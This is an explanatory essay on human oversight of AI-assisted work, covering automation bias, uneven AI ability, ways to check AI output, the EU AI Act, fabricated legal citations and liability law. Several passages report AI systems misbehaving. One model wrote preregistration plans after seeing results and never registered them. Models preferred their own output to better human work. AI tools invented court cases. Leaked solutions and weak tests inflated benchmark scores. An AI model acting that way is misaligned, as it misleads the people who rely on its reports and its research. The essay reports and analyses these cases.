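The confidence that helps experts reject an AI's mistakes can also lead them to reject its correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance (2026)* cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Margondai and colleagues cite another radiology experiment in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

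Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians a set of complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their own judgment, but the trial did not test either explanation.

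GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials have concentrated on how doctors use AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which 60 doctors had AI training first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested ways for doctors to work with AI as a collaborator. The traffic-light trial is part of the same research effort, and its result suggests that doctors can use AI better when they know which answers to question.

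If following the AI is nearly always best, it is reasonable to use fewer human checks. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 women, partly tested the use of fewer checks. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and radiologists then read most of them once instead of twice. Sánchez reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading.

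The trial also counted the cancers found between screenings, which include some that screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so a small increase is possible, but the trial found no sign that reading most scans once instead of twice had made screening less safe. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

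British studies of past mammograms support the same conclusion. According to HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*, replacing the second of two human readers with AI raised detection from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening (2026)* found that one human reader with AI was no less accurate than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, after people settled disagreements between the reader and the AI.

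All of these screening programmes still relied on radiologists' skill. In MASAI a radiologist read every mammogram, and most of those radiologists presumably learned to read them before they had AI, so Bainbridge's warning about the first generation of an automated system applies. The trial shows that one reading by a skilled radiologist with AI can replace two without it, but it doesn't show that a reader who had always relied on AI would do as well.

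Some screening works without a specialist reviewing the images. Sánchez describes a trial of software that checks people with diabetes for eye disease this way. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Researchers measured those rates before the software went into use, which is a better basis for trust than having a tired clinician glance at each result.

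### Checks that need less unaided skill

Software tests are the most familiar way to check work without being able to do it. One expert can write them for many users, but they only catch the failures their author thought to test for. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that weak tests, together with solutions that had leaked to the models, inflated AI success rates on a well-known programming benchmark severalfold.

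If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a small program can verify that every step follows from the rules of logic, so a person can rely on the proof without understanding it. They still have to understand the statement of the theorem, because the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Before Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into formal language. Few questions in medicine or law can be translated this way.

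Comparing an output with its source often takes patience but very little skill. *Counting the Bandages (2026)* calculates when this is worthwhile, using an AI-drafted brief on three companies' financial results. The draft needs nine checks against the published accounts, at three minutes each, so a full check takes 27 minutes. If a missed error would waste ten hours, checking everything saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 4.5%. A junior employee could do this checking but could not use it to judge whether revenue was the right thing to report.

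AI systems can also do some of the checking. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93, so different systems missed different errors. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter just as much to anyone who has to follow them up. *One note in three (2026)*, a study of AI systems that write up medical appointments, cites a company's finding that clinicians spotted errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The company has an interest in that result, but the large gap is a reason not to treat a clinician's approval as proof that a note is correct.

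Finding errors that leave no trace in the output requires an outcome audit, which compares a system's results over many cases with what actually happened. Researchers found the sepsis model's failures this way. Sánchez also describes an audit of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for how ill they were. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm ranked Black patients too low. It predicted spending accurately, so no doctor could have found the fault by checking its scores. When the auditors simulated using a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

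Audits need a trustworthy record of outcomes, and they often come late. Hospitals had been using the sepsis model for some time before anyone outside the company evaluated it. Audits also can't help the patient being treated now, so they reduce the need for a skilled checker but don't eliminate that need.

Organisations can also test the people who check AI output. Many only require a person to review it, but a 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight, cited by Margondai and colleagues, concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight such policies require. Margondai and colleagues propose planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Organisations should also count the correct outputs that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

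## Why is uneven ability harder to manage than a steady error rate?

Suppliers often sum up an AI system's accuracy in a single figure. If the system is equally likely to go wrong on every case, that figure is all a user needs. But suppose the system is right on 99% of common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the work, and on only 60% of the rare cases that make up the rest. Its average accuracy is

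0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

or 95.1%. Out of 1,000 cases it gets 49 wrong, and 40 of those are among the 100 rare cases.

A new user whose first twenty cases are all common has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. They will probably conclude that the system is excellent, and on common cases it is, but they have learned nothing about the rare ones. If the system were right on 95.1% of every kind of case, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row would be 37%, so most users would see an error in their first twenty cases.

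Twenty cases drawn at random would usually include one or two rare ones. But people tend to try a new tool on ordinary work, and some of them work where rare cases seldom turn up. Even a user who sees both kinds has to find out which answers were wrong and notice what they had in common. That takes much longer if the rare tenth is made up of ten kinds of case, each appearing once in a hundred. The average accuracy also applies to only one mix of cases. In a specialist clinic where half the cases are of the rare kind, the same system would be right 79.5% of the time.

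Unevenness can also be useful, because someone who knows where a system is weak can focus their checking there. Suppose a checker has time to review 100 of the 1,000 cases and corrects every error in them.

| System | Cases checked | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95.1% of every kind of case | Any 100 | About 5 | About 44 |
| Uneven | 100 at random | About 5 | About 44 |
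| Uneven | 100 common cases | 1 | 48 |
| Uneven | The 100 rare cases | 40 | 9 |

The uneven system is therefore easier to manage than the steady one if the checker knows where it tends to make mistakes, and harder if the checker looks for mistakes in the wrong places.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds an economic theory on this point, using the picture of a bridge. The pylons are tasks for which the AI has the right answer. Between them it has to fill in, and the longer the span, the larger its likely error. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. A walker who can't see the pylons and won't accept an average above 6 metres should stay off, even though an engineer's figure of 5 makes the bridge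 look safe. A walker who can see them can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. (Nobody can cross a real bridge that way, but users can choose which tasks to give an AI.)

The averages of 5 and 6.8 differ because the engineer counts each span once, however long it is. A benchmark, or standard test, that sampled tasks in the proportions users meet them would also give 6.8, so this part of the argument applies only to tests with too many questions from areas where the AI is strong. Seeing the pylons is useful however the average is calculated.

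### What people infer from a right answer

People's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, so an employer doesn't need to test both. People seem to reason about AI the same way, and this often misleads them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and asked them to reconsider. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

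Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers looked for pairs that did. In one, the language model Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a football player held after several swaps. This made participants more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identically worded question, which it got wrong. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

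To compare eight language models, the researchers trained a program on the survey answers and used it to estimate what people would expect of each model. They then scored how well those expectations matched the results. If *b* is the probability people give to the model answering correctly, the score is *b* when the answer is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger *α* gives misplaced trust more weight. With *α* = 1, GPT-4 had the best score, at 0.569. With *α* = 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if they were 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst score, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, had the best, at 0.392.

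Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. That conclusion depends on a difference in scores of about one percentage point, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The more striking result is that people had little idea where either GPT-4 or Alpaca would fail. When *α* is 99, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and Alpaca about 61%. However, these estimates assume that people have seen only one earlier answer, and regular users see many more.

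A more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. If users give the arithmetic model only arithmetic, it will always be right. Users who see the other model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all their mathematics, and it will get all the single-variable calculus problems wrong.

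### The jagged frontier

The idea of a "jagged frontier" between what AI can and can't do comes from a study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, first reported in 2023. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with a short introduction to using it.

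On 18 tasks inside the frontier, such as proposing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher in quality. On a task outside it, they had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction. On average, GPT-4 reduced the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points.

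The researchers designed that task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong and a careful person could get it right. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people use an AI for tasks beyond its frontier, but not how often they do so at work. It also suggests that professionals can't easily tell where the frontier is, and that a short introduction may not help.

Ability is still uneven in models several generations newer than GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI capability. A manager who compared the two by that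 index would have no reason to expect such a gap.

Each model's results also varied by task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Hong also reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to judge their own work would not reliably reveal these weaknesses.

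Other tests have also found uneven ability. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering.

As models improve, their failures may also become harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test that gave models long projects with thousands of source files. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by comparing several sources. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, met every requirement on 3% of the 91 tasks.

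Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers on the consultant experiment, had a similar experience with the model's successor, Fable 5.2. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026) that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors. He asked the model to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull. Later the model confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but had not found any of them itself. These are one professor's tests, not a controlled study, but they illustrate why checking for factual mistakes may no longer be enough.

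### How an update makes experience out of date

A language model's weak spots can change every few weeks, while a calculator's stay the same. A user who has carefully learned where the old version of a model fails may be worse off after the model improves.

The rare tenth of cases in the opening example might divide equally into two kinds, A and B. The old version is right on 40% of A and 80% of B, so an experienced user has learned to check every A and trust the rest. Then an update raises accuracy on A to 90% but lowers it on B to 50%.

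| Per 1,000 cases | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 common cases | 9 | 9 |
| Errors on 50 A cases | 30 | 5 |
| Errors on 50 B cases | 10 | 25 |
| Total errors by the AI | 49 | 39 |
| Errors left after checking every A case | 19 | 34 |

The supplier can truthfully say that the new version makes a fifth fewer errors, but the number this user misses rises by more than three-quarters. A beginner who checked nothing would benefit from the same update.

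These figures are invented, but recent updates have had uneven effects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. By November, their successors were 17 points apart. If the tasks and marking were the same, one update brought a large gain on Epoch's work and the other brought none. Yet OpenAI reported that the new Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on another test of professional work, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

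An update may also bring back an old weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a problem that had seemed solved. His evidence is users' reactions, which are weaker evidence than testing both versions on the same requests. But someone who had stopped spelling out their instructions because the previous version understood them anyway would have good reason to spell them out again.

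### Choosing skills by type of case

An AI can be strong on some of a profession's cases and weak on others, so it is more useful to ask which types of case the AI is weak or untested on, and whether people do better on those. Asking whether radiologists or consultants in general should keep their skills makes little sense.

In colonoscopy, for example, the software helps less with serrated polyps than with adenomas, so Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing alongside van de Sande and colleagues, want trainees to be taught specifically about serrated polyps and how to recognise the early stages of abnormal growth. They also point out that current software doesn't warn doctors who have left part of the bowel wall out of view or withdrawn the camera too quickly, so doctors still need to be able to check the whole wall and control the withdrawal speed themselves. Budzyń and colleagues reply that serrated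 polyps take more mental effort to detect, and that doctors who use AI might lose more of their skill at finding them than at finding adenomas, though nobody had tested this when they wrote.

The same approach can separate the parts of a researcher's job. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to carry out an original study and preregister it, which means publicly committing to the hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. The model found public data, wrote the code and produced a paper that Mollick thought was better than what second-year doctoral students would write. But it never registered the plans, and it wrote some of them after it had earlier results. Researchers might lose little here by no longer writing code by hand, but they could publish a misleading paper if they didn't know why the plans must come before the results.

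Even when cases can be separated by how well the AI handles them, the skills they require can overlap. A doctor can't search a bowel only for serrated polyps, because they don't know what is there until they have searched. They also need to have seen plenty of ordinary tissue to notice anything unusual. So an employer might test staff mainly on the cases the AI handles badly, but the staff would still have to practice on common ones.

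Recognising an unusual case, however, often takes less skill than solving it. Family doctors regularly refer patients whose illness they couldn't treat. In the opening example, a user who recognised 70 of the 100 rare cases and got reliable help with them would avoid 28 of the 40 errors, even if they couldn't solve any of those cases alone.

### Will progress remove the weak spots?

AI's weak spots may soon disappear, so it would be unwise to choose which skills to keep, or plan a thirty-year career, based only on what AI can't do this year. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles released in 2025 to test reasoning with unfamiliar rules, people succeeded in 62% of attempts and the best AI systems scored under 5%, according to Margondai and colleagues. By September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed scores of 95% and 90% for those two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026)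 reports a score of 99.9% on the next version of the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Gans argues that progress raises overall reliability without making it more even. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. This follows from the assumption that new pylons are placed without regard to where the gaps are. Developers can do better by working on the weaknesses they know about, so the ones most likely to remain are those nobody has measured.

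The problem can go away even if ability stays uneven, as long as the weakest results are good enough. If the spans are 1 and 4 metres, a walker who accepts anything under 6 can cross without looking. If the system in the opening example made a tenth as many errors on every kind of case, it would be right on 99.9% of common cases and 96% of rare ones. That would be good enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for finding cancers. A user who saw only twenty common cases would then have a 98% chance of seeing no errors, and so would learn even less about the rare cases from everyday use.

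### Sending the weak cases to specialists

If an organisation can measure where its AI is weak, it can send those cases to a few specialists and let everyone else rely on the AI. Gans's theory supports this, since a user who knows where a tool is reliable can benefit from it even when using it blindly would do more harm than good. It is difficult, though, to find the weak spots and recognise which cases fall into them.

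A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 100 of the rare ones, enough to measure the system's 60% accuracy to within about ten percentage points. If only one case in a thousand were of the weak type, the test would include about one. Testers therefore have to collect rare cases deliberately, which they can do only if they suspect a particular type matters. Auditors had to compare patients by race to discover that an algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

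Even when people know where an AI is weak, they can route those cases elsewhere only if they can recognise them beforehand. A hospital could easily divert scans from patients under a certain age or from an unusual type of scanner, but it can't do the same with a serrated polyp that nobody has seen.

Mistakes in routing also add errors. Suppose the specialists are right 90% of the time. If they receive exactly the 100 rare cases, they make 10 errors and the AI makes 9 on the rest, for a total of 19 instead of 49. If the hospital recognises only 80 of the rare cases and sends the specialists 90 common ones by mistake, the total rises to about 33. The specialists make nine of those errors on the common cases, where the AI would have made about one.

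Routing works best, then, for cases that are easy to recognise and hard for the AI. Some people still need to be able to do the work unaided, but fewer do, and they get more practice. If ten doctors would each see ten difficult cases a year, one specialist could see all hundred. The hospital would then depend heavily on that specialist and on knowing the AI's weak spots, which the next update might change. To keep track of them, it could save a set of test cases with known answers, including plenty of rare ones, and run each new version on them before using it on patients' scans.

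## Who answers in law for an AI-assisted decision, and what must that person be able to do?

If a hospital sends its difficult scans to a specialist and leaves the rest to AI, somebody still has to sign the reports that the specialist never sees. The legal requirements for that person vary by country and profession, and discussions of them often treat three separate requirements as one. A rule can require someone to review the AI's output, require the reviewer to be competent to review it, or require a person to be able to do the task without the AI.

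Someone can review work without being competent to judge it, or be competent to judge it without being able to do it unaided. A clerk who looks up every case in a legal brief has reviewed the citations, even if they couldn't judge the argument. A senior partner may judge the argument well but take days to find the cases without a research tool. Laws and professional rules often require review and sometimes require competence, but they seldom require anyone to be able to work unaided.

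### Where the law does require unaided skill

The clearest exceptions are in transport. US aviation rules require airline pilots to fly a departure and an arrival by hand during simulator training. STCW, an international convention on seafarers' training, requires officers in charge of a watch on larger seagoing ships to be able to find the ship's position from the sun and stars. Its guidance lets them use software for the calculations, but they must still be able to take the sightings themselves.

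Both rules prepare people to take over when a system fails and the work can't wait for it to come back. Pilots have to repeat their manual flying, but the rule for ships' officers protects against never-skilling better than against deskilling. Officers have to learn celestial navigation to qualify, but can then usually renew their certificates by showing enough recent service at sea, even if they didn't use a sextant.

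Doctors and lawyers are in much the same position as the ships' officers. Most had to pass examinations without AI before they could practise, and few ever retake them. A licence is therefore reasonable evidence that its holder once had the skill.

### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act describes the person who oversees an AI system in more detail than most laws do. Its oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of that class, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

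Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
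- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

A recruiter could do all of this without being able to rank 500 job applications by hand. Somebody must be able to stop the system safely, for example, but nothing in the article requires anyone to be able to carry on with the work afterwards.

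Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. The Act does not define the necessary competence. It most naturally means competence to oversee the system, which for many systems takes much less skill than doing the task. For some systems, though, the two may require the same skill. An overseer who can't search a bowel unaided can't check whether a polyp detector has missed a polyp, and so arguably lacks the necessary competence. This argument rests on the Act's wording, and no court has yet ruled on it.

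One paragraph of Article 14 comes closer to requiring people to do the task themselves. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. Comparing two faces is the same work the system did, but the rule doesn't cover matches the system misses. National or EU law can waive the rule for police, border control, migration and asylum work.

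In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament warned the Act's drafters that people who trust AI too much miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The final Act mentions automation bias but does not repeat this warning.

Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias belongs to the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the choice of staff, which all affect whether people over-rely on the system. They think it plausible to read a matching duty for the deployer into Article 26(2), and argue that a warning notice alone should not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

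Such duties would be difficult to enforce. One wrong decision does not prove automation bias, since a careful person could have made the same mistake. Proving it usually requires a pattern across many decisions, and sometimes nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine records, such as time stamps showing that a reviewer approved cases too quickly to have read them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A missed polyp may take years to become a cancer, and by then a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the evidence.

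These oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes medical devices among these products. The rules will not cover systems already in use on those dates unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using today's polyp detector for years without coming under Article 26(2).

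The Omnibus also softened a general duty that already applies. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), Article 26(2) kept its stricter wording.

### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers have no such grace period, because courts have applied lawyers' existing duties to AI. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA) advised that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can and can't do, and must check its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't have to reread every contract in the full set. But lawyers can't rely on the tool alone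 for work that calls for professional judgement. The opinion is guidance on the ABA's model rules, and each state sets its own rules.

That approach works only if the lawyer can read a contract well enough to carry out the test, so a firm needs at least some people who can still do the work.

The leading English decision, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), concerns a barrister, Sarah Forey, who represented a homeless man against the council. She cited a case called *El Gendi*, which does not exist. The High Court of Justice found that the reference number she gave belonged to a dispute over a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" a council to house someone while it reviews their case, but under the statute it only "may".

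These mistakes take different amounts of skill to catch. Anyone can search for a case name in a free database and see that nothing comes up. To notice the second mistake, someone has to open the statute and see why one word matters. To repair the argument, a lawyer would have to know that a council can act unlawfully even when the law gives it a choice, and then show that this council had. A rule that only requires checking whether cases exist would leave the most skilled part of the work unchecked.

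The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, such as official records of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty is the same when somebody else did the research, just as a solicitor answers for a trainee's work. The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure their lawyers comply, and warned that judges will ask whether they have done so. A public reprimand will rarely be enough, and heavier penalties range from paying the other side's costs to prison for contempt, which requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true.

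Forey denied using AI. The court referred her to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings. In a second case, decided at the same time, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court referred him to his regulator too.

Both were failures to check. English barristers must be able to draft accurate court documents and cite the law properly from their first day in practice. This comes close to requiring that they can do the work unaided, but supervisors confirm it only once, at the end of training, and the standard doesn't require them to do so with the AI switched off.

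Invented citations have become common. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed an estimated 712 court decisions about them in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-software vendor Vaquill.

Those figures don't show that lawyers are becoming less skilled. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records who used the AI in each case, and many were people representing themselves. The database includes only fabrications that somebody caught, and the total also depends on how many people use AI and how hard opponents and judges look. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading specialised research tools, though legal tools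 have probably improved since. It also describes an American rule change that requires verification in court filings that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate. This is again a duty to review, and a patient person with a legal database could meet most of it.

### A doctor who follows the AI, or overrules it

Negligence law, by contrast, sets no task in advance. After a patient comes to harm, a court decides whether the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and whether that caused the harm. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they did what a responsible body of doctors would accept as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the accepted practice must stand up to logical analysis.

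*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies a similar approach in American law to AI advice. A doctor's liability depends on whether they gave the usual care, and only indirectly on whether the AI was right. The table shows the four situations in which the patient is harmed.

| AI's advice | What the doctor did | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
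| Usual care, and right for this patient | Rejected it | Liable |
| Usual care, but wrong for this patient | Followed it | Not liable |
| Unusual care, but right for this patient | Rejected it | Not liable |
| Unusual care, and wrong for this patient | Followed it | Liable |

The legally safest course for a doctor is to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, but this gives up much of the benefit of a system that performs better than they do. The safest course will change if following AI advice becomes usual care.

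The table applies better to choosing a treatment than to searching an image. If a radiologist and the software both miss a tumour, the court will hear experts on whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The radiologist can't simply blame the software. Never having learned to spot such tumours doesn't help either, because the English Court of Appeal held in *Wilsher* (1986) that a junior doctor has to meet the standard of the post they fill.

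But competent colleagues set that standard, and they may lose the skill too. If most colonoscopists became worse at searching for polyps without AI, a doctor who missed one during an outage might be no worse than the rest, and so not negligent. Negligence law therefore does much less to stop a whole profession from losing a skill than to stop one doctor from neglecting it. Under *Bolitho*, judges can reject a practice that everyone follows, but they seldom do.

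Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions of each case differed only in the information about AI.

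| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct AI, the share of participants who sided with the patient rose by 17 and 14 percentage points in the two cases. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection, and chance could explain the small differences. When the researchers also told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49% in the brain-bleed case and by less in the cancer case.

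These people read a short summary online and didn't deliberate, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides. Still, the result suggests that radiologists have a legal incentive to accept every mark the software makes. A radiologist who rightly dismisses 99 false marks and wrongly dismisses one will be sued only over the one. But accepting every mark sends more healthy patients for tests and gives up the judgement that the hospital kept the radiologist for. Good records of the software's false alarms would help a court to see the 99 correct dismissals as well.

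### Taking the blame for a system

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

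One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had indicated that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France flight 447, whose pilots made serious errors after the autopilot disconnected. But the airline industry had pilots fly manually less and less, and then relied on them to do it in the hardest conditions.

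A person in a crumple zone usually had some control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber's safety arrangements were inadequate and its software did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Watching the road was her job and she could have done it, but Uber had given her a kind of monitoring that people do badly for long periods.

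A fair test of whether someone should answer for an error in AI-assisted work is whether they had the information, time, authority and skill to prevent it. Employers control most of these. If a hospital cuts the time for each scan and no longer has radiologists practise reading scans without AI, but still requires their signature, it leaves them responsible for errors while taking away the means to prevent them. Training radiologists helps only with errors that a skilled person could see. Nobody reading one patient's chart could have found the flaw in the algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, so making doctors answer for it would not protect patients.

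### Moving liability to makers and deployers

The obvious remedy is to make the developers and deployers who control the system liable for its failures. A developer can correct a fault for every hospital at once and can afford to audit outcomes. A deployer can change the staffing or switch the system off.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient because a doctor also made a mistake. When an injury is slow to appear, as a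 missed cancer may be, the patient can have up to 25 years to claim.

However, a wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. If a detector's maker discloses that it misses one polyp in twenty, and that is as safe as the public is entitled to expect, a patient whose polyp it missed may have no claim against the maker. The Directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, so it does not help a client who lost money because their lawyer relied on an invented case. It also does not make a hospital liable merely for using AI. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault claims over AI easier, including those against users, but withdrew it in 2025.

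Opponents of moving liability from professionals to AI makers worry that professionals who no longer answer for errors will stop looking for them. Makers also can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and if they were liable, some would stop selling to hospitals or charge more. These are better reasons to divide liability according to what each party controls than to leave it with whoever signs.

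Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between the person in the driving seat and the company behind the self-driving system. Once the scheme is in force, the company will answer if an authorised self-driving car drives badly by itself, and the person will not commit an offence. But the person will have to take over when the car gives proper notice, and will be responsible for the driving from then on. The Act therefore removes the impossible job of supervising a machine every second, but the person still needs to know how to drive in order to take over.

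### Accepting liability to prove a skill

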